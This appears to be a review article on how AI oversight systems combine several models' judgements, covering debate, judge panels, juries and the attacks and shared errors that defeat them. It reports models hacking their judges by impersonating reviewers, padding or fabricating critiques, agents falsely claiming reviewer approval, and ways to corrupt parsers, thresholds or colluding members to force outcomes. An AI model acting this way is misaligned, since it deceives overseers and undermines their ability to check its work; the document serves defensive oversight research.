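# The aggregation step in multi-model oversight: how exposed it is, and designs that spread it out

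## How oversight by several models ends in one decision

AI developers use AI models to check the work of other AI models, since people cannot read all the code, answers and agent transcripts these models produce. A single checking model brings its own biases, and *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) calls a lone judge "a single point of statistical failure". The usual remedy is to ask several models, but their outputs must then be combined into one decision, such as whether to accept a code change or raise an alarm.

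The aggregation step is the point where several models' outputs become one decision, score or answer. The aggregator is whatever performs this step, which can be a formula, a program, another model or a person. The members are the models whose outputs it combines. A step is decisive if corrupting it alone is enough to change the outcome. Aggregation steps are often decisive, but researchers have studied them less than the members. Acharya and colleagues found no earlier work on panels of AI judges that analysed how this step fails.

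### Where the step sits

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge then picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The debaters are the members and the judge is the aggregator. Because each debater argues to win, the result depends entirely on the judge's verdict, not on whether the debaters agree.

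Panels of judges or monitors work in parallel. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the safety research group Apollo Research had 16 models rate sessions of coding agents for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophe), and tried averaging the ratings of several models. The user then chooses the lowest rating that counts as an alert. Here the aggregation step has two parts, an average and a threshold, and different people may control them.

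The third arrangement uses models that nobody trusts individually. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a program that draws a candidate output from one model at random and checks how probable that output is under every model. The closer the lowest of those probabilities are to the average, the more likely the program is to release the candidate. After a fixed number of failed tries, it abstains, meaning that it gives no output because the models do not agree enough. The aggregator is a formula, so no model makes the final decision.

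To compare the three, suppose a coding agent proposes a change to a program. Five models read the change, and each scores from 0 to 10 how safe it is to merge (add to the main code). A rule then turns the five scores into a merge or a refusal. The threshold is 7, and rules that count votes treat a score of 7 or more as an approval. A model that works properly gives 2 to a harmful change and 8 to a sound one. If one of the five models reads the others' reports and decides, the scheme resembles a debate before a judge. If a program averages the scores, it is a panel, and if all five models must approve, it is a crude consensus.

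### Four ways to a wrong result

Some of the five may be corrupted, because an attacker has altered them or because training has left them with aims of their own. The worst case is a Byzantine member, which may behave in any way, including lying and coordinating with others. The term comes from distributed computing. Members collude when they coordinate to push the outcome away from what honest members would reach.

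All five members can also be wrong without an attacker. A shared error is the same mistake made by several members without coordination, for instance because their training overlaps. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) considers two checkers, one that accepts 10% of false claims and one that accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the figure is 5%, and the weaker checker catches nothing that the better one misses. Because the two agree, the error raises no alarm. The merge log shows the same five approvals for a shared error as for collusion, but the defences differ. Keeping the members from communicating makes collusion harder but does not help catch a flaw that each would have missed alone.

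An aggregator that works correctly can still be misled by what it reads. In judge hacking, a trained model learns to win a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of giving better answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to critique the solutions, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but critiques were then sometimes too short to say enough. In code review, a reviewer could similarly write a long and alarming report that sways the model reading all five reports.

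The remaining weak points surround the aggregation step. The first is the parser, the program that extracts a score from a member's text. In the panels that Acharya and colleagues tested, malformed output became a score of zero. Across 13 judges this happened in 3.4% of cases on one benchmark, but for the smallest judge it reached 33% on that benchmark's multilingual prompts. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, had to regrade a set of results because an answer extractor that looked for the first letter had shifted one model's measured accuracy by 0.26. Both errors were accidents, but they show how much an attacker could do at the parser. The effect of a stray zero also depends on the direction of the scale. In the merge example, it counts against the change. Four 8s and a zero average 6.4, so the change is refused. On a severity scale such as Apollo's, where high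 numbers mean danger, the same fallback would make an unreadable warning look like a clean session.

The choice of threshold and models can decide a case before any model reads it. Apollo Research describes an agent that ran a full production pipeline when its task was to fix a bug and write tests. The reference severity was 8, and the models' scores ran from 2 to 7, so an alert threshold of 7 catches this session with some monitors and misses it with others. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* presents a two-stage monitor whose first stage has a threshold of 6 in one configuration and 7 in a cheaper one. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compares all ten three-judge panels that can be formed from a pool of five judges. The two most accurate panels have judges from three vendors, and panels with two judges from one vendor rank lower.

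An agent may also misreport the outcome, in which case the rule is never applied. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In some cases the agent falsely claimed to have approval from reviewing agents.

### Counting what has to fail

For every such scheme, we can ask how few members, or which single component, would have to fail to change the outcome. The answers below for the merge example assume that the uncorrupted members score correctly and that the parser and threshold work.

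| Rule | Corrupted members needed to merge the harmful change | Corrupted members needed to stop the sound change |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads the other reports and decides | 1 (that model) | 1 (that model) |
| Mean of the scores | 4 | 1 |
| Median of the scores | 3 | 3 |
| Majority of approvals | 3 | 3 |
| Any one can block | 5 | 1 |
| All must approve | 5 | 1 |

If scores must stay between 0 and 10 and honest members give a harmful change a 2, four of the five members must be corrupted to push the mean high enough to merge it. Three corrupted members that all report 10, together with two honest 2s, average only 6.8, which is below the threshold of 7. But if the parser accepts a score of 27, one corrupted member can merge the change alone, because four 2s and a 27 average exactly 7.

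Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move an aggregate arbitrarily far. A single corrupted input can do this to a mean, however many inputs there are, and Acharya and colleagues prove that the possible bias in a panel of judges is likewise unlimited at any panel size. A median of five scores stays within the range of the honest ones if two are corrupted, but three corrupted scores can move it arbitrarily far. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) shows that the median's breakdown point approaches one half as the number of members grows. The geometric median, which extends the idea to scores on several attributes at once, has the same breakdown point. No robust averaging rule can exceed one half, because *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that any such rule needs more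 than twice as many members as there are corrupted ones.

The rows for the median and the majority match because, in this example, the median of five scores reaches 7 exactly when at least three scores do. The last two rows also match as long as every reviewer responds. If any one reviewer can block a merge, a reviewer that crashes counts as having no objection, so anyone who can stop the reviewers' messages from arriving can merge anything, whereas if all reviewers must approve, stopping those messages prevents every merge.

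Shared errors lower all the numbers in the middle column. If two honest members overlook the flaw, one corrupted member is enough to get it past a majority vote. If four overlook it, one corrupted member is enough even when all five must approve. If all five overlook it, the flaw gets through without any corruption.

### Forcing approval and forcing refusal

The two columns trade off against each other. If a rule merges a change when at least q of n members approve, an attacker needs q members to force a bad merge and n − q + 1 to force a refusal, since a refusal means leaving fewer than q approvals. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, which is six with five members, so each extra approval the operator requires makes obstruction easier by one member. The mean does worse in the example, where an attacker needs four members to force a merge but only one to force a refusal. A rule that requires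 four approvals out of five also takes four members to force a merge, but it takes two to force a refusal.

More elaborate schemes involve the same trade-off. Users of the program by Kalai and colleagues specify how many models they assume to be safe. If they set that number to one, the bound on unsafe outputs still holds, but an adversary can force the program to abstain. At this setting, the test compares the lowest probability that any model gives a candidate output with the average, so one model can make nearly every candidate fail by giving almost no probability to anything the others would produce.

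In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) observed obstruction in practice. They had eight honest agents try to settle on a common number and added one to four Byzantine agents, never more than a third of the group, which is the classical limit for such protocols. The Byzantine agents mostly kept the group from agreeing before time ran out and rarely caused an invalid agreement. The rarity of invalid agreements is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompt told the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement. An agent instructed to steer the group towards a particular number might have caused more of them.

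The harm from a forced refusal depends on what the scheme refuses. A feature can usually wait a day, but when one corrupted reviewer holds up a security fix, the hole stays open. An operator whose merges keep stalling also has a strong reason to require fewer approvals, and then an attacker can get a bad change merged by corrupting fewer reviewers.

### Why more members do not protect the step

Enlarging the panel helps much more against an attacker who has to corrupt members one by one than against errors the members share. The attacker must corrupt five members to control a majority of nine, compared with three for a majority of five. To measure shared error, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the standard. By the Condorcet jury theorem, the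 majority verdict of independent, better-than-chance voters approaches certainty as their number grows, so nine independent judges should have been nearly perfect. But the judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) for k judges with average correlation φ, makes nine such judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five are already equivalent to 1.96, and no number of judges gives more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges.

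More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' answers hardly helped. Kohli tried established weighting methods, some with access to the correct answers, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. Removing a judge raised accuracy in six cases out of nine. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure on legal questions, where a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843 and the best single model scored 0.905. Models that erred on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Chen notes that, in general, a vote that returns one of its members' answers cannot be right when every member is wrong, which happened 7.9% of the time on one set of coding tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)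 both report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Apollo Research did find that averages across providers beat every individual monitor, although the reference scores in that study also came from a pipeline of language models. The two findings are compatible. Some models habitually rate severity harshly and others leniently, so their errors partly cancel when averaged, but errors don't cancel when all the models choose the same wrong option.

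Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part common to all judges and a part of its own. Averaging over more judges shrinks only the individual part, and disagreement between judges reveals only that part, so the scores alone cannot show how large the common error is. Optimisation makes the common error worse. For example, a coding agent that drafts fifty versions of a change and submits the one with the highest average score is in effect searching for the common error, even if nobody intended it.

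Some components also remain single points of failure no matter how many reviewers there are. If nine reviewers report to one deciding model, an attacker still needs to corrupt only that model, and a single parser may read all nine reports. If any reviewer can block a change, adding reviewers also means that more sound changes are blocked. When each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, independently of the others, five reviewers block 23% of them and nine block 37%.

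## A debate decided by one judge model

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can neither answer nor check unaided. Both debaters commit to an answer before they argue, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use only the opening answer, hoping that a model trained against a strong opponent has learned to give answers that survive criticism.

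Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until the first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point still in dispute, not compare every destination. The same method works for counting the prime numbers below some huge limit. One debater states the total and the totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number. The judge then checks the addition and tests whether that number is prime.

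Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. Their judge, H, can only do computations whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question. If one model proposes an answer x and H checks it, the method can solve the problems in the class NP. If an opposing model then replies with y, the answer is "yes" when there is some x that H accepts against every possible y. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" to this condition. With polynomially many turns and perfect debaters, the method solves every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger than NP. H makes the final check however long the debate is, and the theorem assumes that H makes it correctly.

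The judge is therefore the decisive step. Corrupting one debater achieves much less if the judge is competent, because the other debater gains by exposing a lie. Corrupting both debaters is enough to mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea, since the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. In a post about their experiments, Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge, so they recommend debate for training models that do not yet collude.

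In a small 2018 experiment, debate corrected most of a judge's errors, but the judge's weaknesses still shaped which lies succeeded. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues had two programs that saw the whole image, one honest and one lying, take turns choosing the pixels, and the judge sided with the honest one on 88.9% of images. The judge's mistakes with random pixels had been spread fairly widely over the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8s and 9s. A 5 passed easily for an 8, probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not point to the blank space that rules out an 8.

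The outcome also varies with the judge when the judges are language models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave several judge models debates from the same pool. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

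### Training against a judge that never changes

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, but the debaters in that comparison had not been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues did train a model to debate, using competition mathematics so that they could check the judge against an answer key. The model being trained, called the policy, is in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge is fixed and smaller, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and can solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, which imitates a future where each generation of models supervises a stronger successor.

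Each protocol's name gives the order of turns. In A, the policy writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. In AB, the policy also plays a critic, which argues against the solution before the judge decides. ABA adds a rebuttal by the solver. The judge votes eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r, so six favourable votes give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the two rewards add up to one, each role can gain only if the other loses. But the policy plays both roles with one set of weights, so an attacker who had altered it would control both sides of the debate.

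To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Accuracy alone can fail to show that a judge accepts almost everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 74 of the correct ones and 20 of the 25 wrong ones is right 79% of the time, with an MCC of 0.34. A judge that accepts 60 correct ones and 6 wrong ones has the same accuracy but an MCC of 0.51. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

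At its best point, training with AB reached 74.7% accuracy on held-out problems, compared with 72.6% for A. A run rewarded directly from the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between A and that run. The two-point lead is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they note that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

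What happened after the peak matters more, because a developer working on a task without an answer key cannot see where the peak is and so cannot stop there. Under A, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's MCC declined steadily. Under AB, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

Under A, the solver inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its outputs contained them by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the solver did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable.

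### When the critic does the hacking

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In the preliminary runs without word limits, where long critiques won almost every debate, accuracy collapsed during training. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

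The restriction capped the critique at 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length, but the judge could miss a subtle mistake that takes more words to explain. The limits did not make the critic honest. It used bold type and capitals and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In most runs it was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but its reward of 1 − r gave it no credit for doing so, and it ended up attacking and nitpicking just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solver.

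Whoever chooses the limit can influence the verdict without changing any model. A critic that wins nearly every debate is easy to notice even without an answer key, but a limit that slightly favours one side would be much harder to detect on tasks where nobody knows the right answers.

A further experiment weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words. The judge stayed reliable longest under ABA, followed by AB and then A. With the rebuttal, its accuracy came close to the normal judge's accuracy under AB, so the extra turn made up for part of the judge's weakness. The arguments got worse. Under AB, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

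The researchers also trained a critic alone, with the answer key, on solutions from a fixed solver. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A policy of this class can therefore learn which solutions are wrong, but has more difficulty convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may not revise its first verdict.

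### Eight votes from one model

All eight votes on an exchange come from the same model reading the same text, so averaging them makes the reward less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. Suppose the judge accepts a particular wrong solution 90% of the time. A single vote usually gives the solver 1 and sometimes 0. Averaging eight votes leaves the expected reward at 0.9 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.30 to about 0.11. With a thousand votes, the solver would almost always get a reward close to 0.9 for a wrong answer.

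Averaging the judge's votes removes only the chance variation between them. It leaves the judge's systematic errors in place, just as averaging a panel's votes leaves the errors its members share. It may even make a systematic error easier to exploit, because a steadier reward helps the policy learn which wrong solutions score well. The extra votes also don't protect against corruption, because an attacker who alters the judge alters all eight votes.

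Kenton and colleagues suspect that a more capable judge would not solve this either. They hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws unless something in the training process counteracts it. In their experiments, the critic provided that counteracting effect.

### Does a better judge help?

The hypothesis doesn't specify how quickly or how much a policy will hack its judge. Kenton and colleagues write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, which suggests that the speed depends on the gap in ability between them. Alternatively, it might depend on the judge's own ability, regardless of the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations using 12 pairings of policy and judge, without a critic.

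The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion. The task was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each judge saw a problem and a solution and answered only whether the final answer was correct. Wang measured a judge's initial ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Wang measured hacking by the share of wrong answers the judge accepted late in training, rescaled so that 0 means no change from the start and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. The best judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, a score of 0.37. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from 45% to 99%.

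Judges with higher AUC were fooled less deeply. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.69 between AUC and the depth of hacking, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Between the gap and the depth of hacking it was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. One planned comparison also counts against the gap explanation. The smaller policy fooled its 3-billion-parameter judge about 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled its 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the gap in the judge's favour was larger for the first pair. If the gap explained the hacking, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have held out at least as long.

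These results favour the judge's own ability but don't settle the matter. Wang defines the gap as a transformed AUC minus a constant for each policy, and with only two policies the two measures move almost together. Wang concludes that 12 pairings cannot formally separate them. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment hardly tests the case Kenton and colleagues studied. All the models are also far smaller than those developers now need to supervise, and the judges answered without reasoning.

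The judges could accept ordinary errors. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Training raised the judges' acceptance rates in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded them, but average accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairings. Size is also not a safe guide when choosing a judge, since the depth of hacking ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families.

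### The errors that judges make

A judge can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and a critic affects the two errors differently. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, without any training. They compared debate with a baseline called consultancy, in which a model argues for its own answer and nobody replies. In debate, a critic also took part and could agree or disagree.

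Judges who saw only one side's argument were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong. In three of the five pairings, adding a critic made judges accept wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for it, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Not every judge errs toward accepting answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was too reluctant to accept correct answers when it saw them without any argument.

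In the other two pairings, debate had no effect. There the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts as judge. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31%, and mostly summarised what each side had said. A later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes the condition for debate to help as a capability threshold that the judge has to reach.

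Where debate did help, the judges' accuracy ended up within three points of the critics' on the study's measure. This is useful if the critic is honest. These critics were not trained to win, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object to a wrong answer, an error they shared with the model that wrote it. Kenton and colleagues' critics, which were trained to win, objected to almost everything. The same kind of judge can be pushed into approving bad answers or refusing good ones, depending on which role learns to exploit it.

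A single critique was enough in these experiments. In the three pairings where debate helped, further rounds of argument left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged. A rebuttal did help in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, but this does not contradict the finding, because those runs used a weakened judge and a critic that had learned to bluff.

### What a safety case assumes about the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Debate training is supposed to keep the agent's rate of wrong answers below some limit, and continued training during use to hold it there. The judge is a model that simulates human judgement.

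Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to cancel out during training, so they are concerned only with systematic ones. Their argument requires that human judgement stay close enough to reality and that the judge model's simulation stay close enough to human judgement. To check the first condition, they propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. They admit that the results may not carry over to other fields and that nobody yet knows how low the error has to be. The second condition could fail if the judge deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. They would use tests to show that the judge is incapable of such scheming, but they doubt that this will work for sufficiently capable judges. They expect good judgements to be among the hardest parts of the case to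 secure.

The training experiments make the first bound harder to establish than trial debates alone would suggest. Wang's best judge accepted 16% of wrong answers before the policy was trained against it and 47% afterwards, although the judge had not changed. The error rate on ordinary debates is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on debates from a policy that has had thousands of attempts to learn what the judge accepts. The trial debaters would need the same training, against the same judge, as the system in the safety case.

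Repeating the debate is a weaker safeguard than it appears, for the same reason as the eight votes. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating each of the agent's research papers several times and using a paper only if it passes every time. If a judge accepts a false paper 10% of the time, purely by chance, the paper will pass ten debates about once in ten billion cases. But if the paper exploits a systematic error by the judge and passes each debate 99% of the time, it will pass all ten in about 90% of cases. A sound paper that passes each debate 95% of the time will pass all ten in only about 60% of cases, so the rule would reject such sound papers more often than this kind of false one.

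Buhl and colleagues limit the damage by restricting the agent to low-stakes work, where a few mistakes can do little harm. This protects well against scattered errors, but they point out that a scheming agent could save its harmful outputs for the cases the judge cannot catch, and that these outputs could do harm in combination.

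## A debate decided by a jury

A debater can win with a lie even when the judge is rarely wrong, provided the debater can choose which question the judge finally has to answer. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argued that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of the points a debate could end on, and a lying debater has 500 possible lines of argument, each ending on a different point. The chance that at least one of them ends on a point the judge gets wrong is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. The real figure would be lower, since the honest debater also influences where the argument goes, but a low error rate protects a judge much less than it seems to.

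UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human judge as a function H that takes a question and returns an answer with some randomness. It assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim while the other, Bob, attacks it, and Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that holds up no matter which answers, up to that fraction, are wrong. The difficulty lies in μ, because people may be wrong about very few of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters bring them a strange set of questions that falls almost entirely within those few.

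Voudouris's partial remedy is to have a jury of several people judge the debate. If each of five jurors is wrong about 1% of the final points, and their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong about only one point in 100,000. The debater with 500 lines of argument then has a 0.5% chance of finding one that wins. If all five jurors have the same blind spots, the chance is still 99.3%. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), which Voudouris wrote with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, develops this argument and proposes diverse juries. It leaves open whether jurors should confer, whether confident jurors should count for more, and whether to mix people with models. A UK AISI research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, also lists pooling, confidence weighting and discussion as unsolved problems.

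### The Condorcet jury theorem

The case for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the theorem in 1785. If n jurors vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n. With five jurors who are each right 60% of the time, exactly three are right in 34.6% of cases, four in 25.9% and all five in 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such jurors it is right 98% of the time. The theorem works just as strongly in the other direction. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2%.

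A debater who finds a blind spot common to the jurors moves them from the first situation to the second without changing anything about the jurors. Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time on four fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Their average is still 60%, and a majority of five is still right 68% of the time on the usual mix of questions, so testing them on that mix would not reveal the problem. If a debater steers every debate to the questions in the bad fifth, a single juror is right 20% of the time and the majority only 6%. Aggregation can then, in Voudouris's words, "amplify rather than correct error". Enlarging the jury would improve its record on the usual mix and worsen it on the questions the debater picks.

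### People as jurors

Carro and colleagues compared juries with single judges, using both people and models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned it, and the false one is that the government only paid for exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

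The human experiments yielded 507 judgements, one per participant. The researchers also asked about a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all, and kept roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong about it. They assembled the voting juries after the experiments, forming 72 groups of three from people in three of the experiments who had read the same debate. They then either counted the votes or weighted each one by the juror's stated confidence. In two of those three experiments, participants conferred after voting, in groups of two to four people or with two models that argued for opposite statements, but the juries used only the votes from before these discussions.

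| Judges | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Three people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People who confer | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person who confers with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of one model, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
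| Three copies of one model, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Seven copies of one model that confer | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from several models that confer | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

In the rows without a discussion stage that use a vote, the figures count correct juries, and in the others they count correct individuals.

Most of the human juries' 19-point improvement came from the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the jurors, 58.6% of individuals were right after the debate. For three independent jurors of that accuracy, Condorcet's formula predicts a correct majority 62.8% of the time, close to the 62.5% in the table. The comparison is approximate because the juries used only two thirds of those judgements, but it suggests that voting itself added about four points. The juries gained more than individuals partly because they started lower. Slightly fewer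 than half of the individuals were right before the debate, and a majority vote among such people is right even less often. Carro and colleagues found the juries' improvement statistically significant (p = .028), but that test compares the same juries before and after the debate, so it does not show that a jury beats a single judge.

Weighting by confidence got 47 of the 72 juries right, compared with 45 for a simple majority. Weighting has some support beyond those two juries, because people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. But debaters can also influence confidence. When a single model argued for one statement without an opponent, its readers' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell slightly. A debater can therefore gain with a weighted jury by making jurors who already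 believe the lie more certain of it, without convincing anyone new.

Conferring had a similar effect. Groups talked for three to ten minutes while a neutral coordinator kept the discussion going. Their accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The jury's composition mattered more than its voting rule. Among the 36 juries where most members began with the correct general belief, simple majorities were right 83.3% of the time after the debate. Among the other 36, the debate raised this figure from 19.4% to 41.7%, so most were still wrong.

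### Models as jurors

None of the jury protocols significantly improved the model judges' accuracy, although the juries and single model judges together made more than 75,000 decisions. The models could often identify the right statement from their training, so for the jury experiments Carro and colleagues instructed each judge to start from a true or a false general belief. This is why most of the model juries in the table begin near 50%. Panels had three or seven judges, split so that either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. The uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels drew on five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each judge also received a demographic persona.

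The judges in the uniform panels differed too little for voting to help much. In three-judge panels, reading the debate raised the accuracy of judges who started with a true belief from 91.2% to 97.1%, and lowered the accuracy of those who started with a false one from 10.9% to 3.9%. When judges hold their beliefs this firmly, whichever belief two of the three share decides the vote. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change the final accuracy under any protocol. The experiment is therefore clear evidence of how voting handles a shared error, but much weaker evidence of how it handles jurors who make different mistakes. The judges' instructions were also somewhat contradictory. Each judge had to answer from the assigned point of view but also revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some may have kept a false belief because they were following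 instructions.

Model juries fare little better without implanted beliefs. *SLMJury* (2026) had small language models judge whether answers were correct, with no debate beforehand, and tested every three-model jury that could be formed from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. All ten juries scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, because the best judges shared most of their mistakes. When the models discussed the answers, no group did better than its strongest member.

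### When the jurors confer

Discussion puts the jurors' independence at risk, and in uniform panels it mostly led judges to follow the majority. In three-judge panels, a judge who disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer during the discussion 25.1% of the time, while judges in the majority changed theirs 8.2% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Forced consensus was also the least accurate protocol. It lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% overall, mainly because accuracy in panels with a true-belief majority fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

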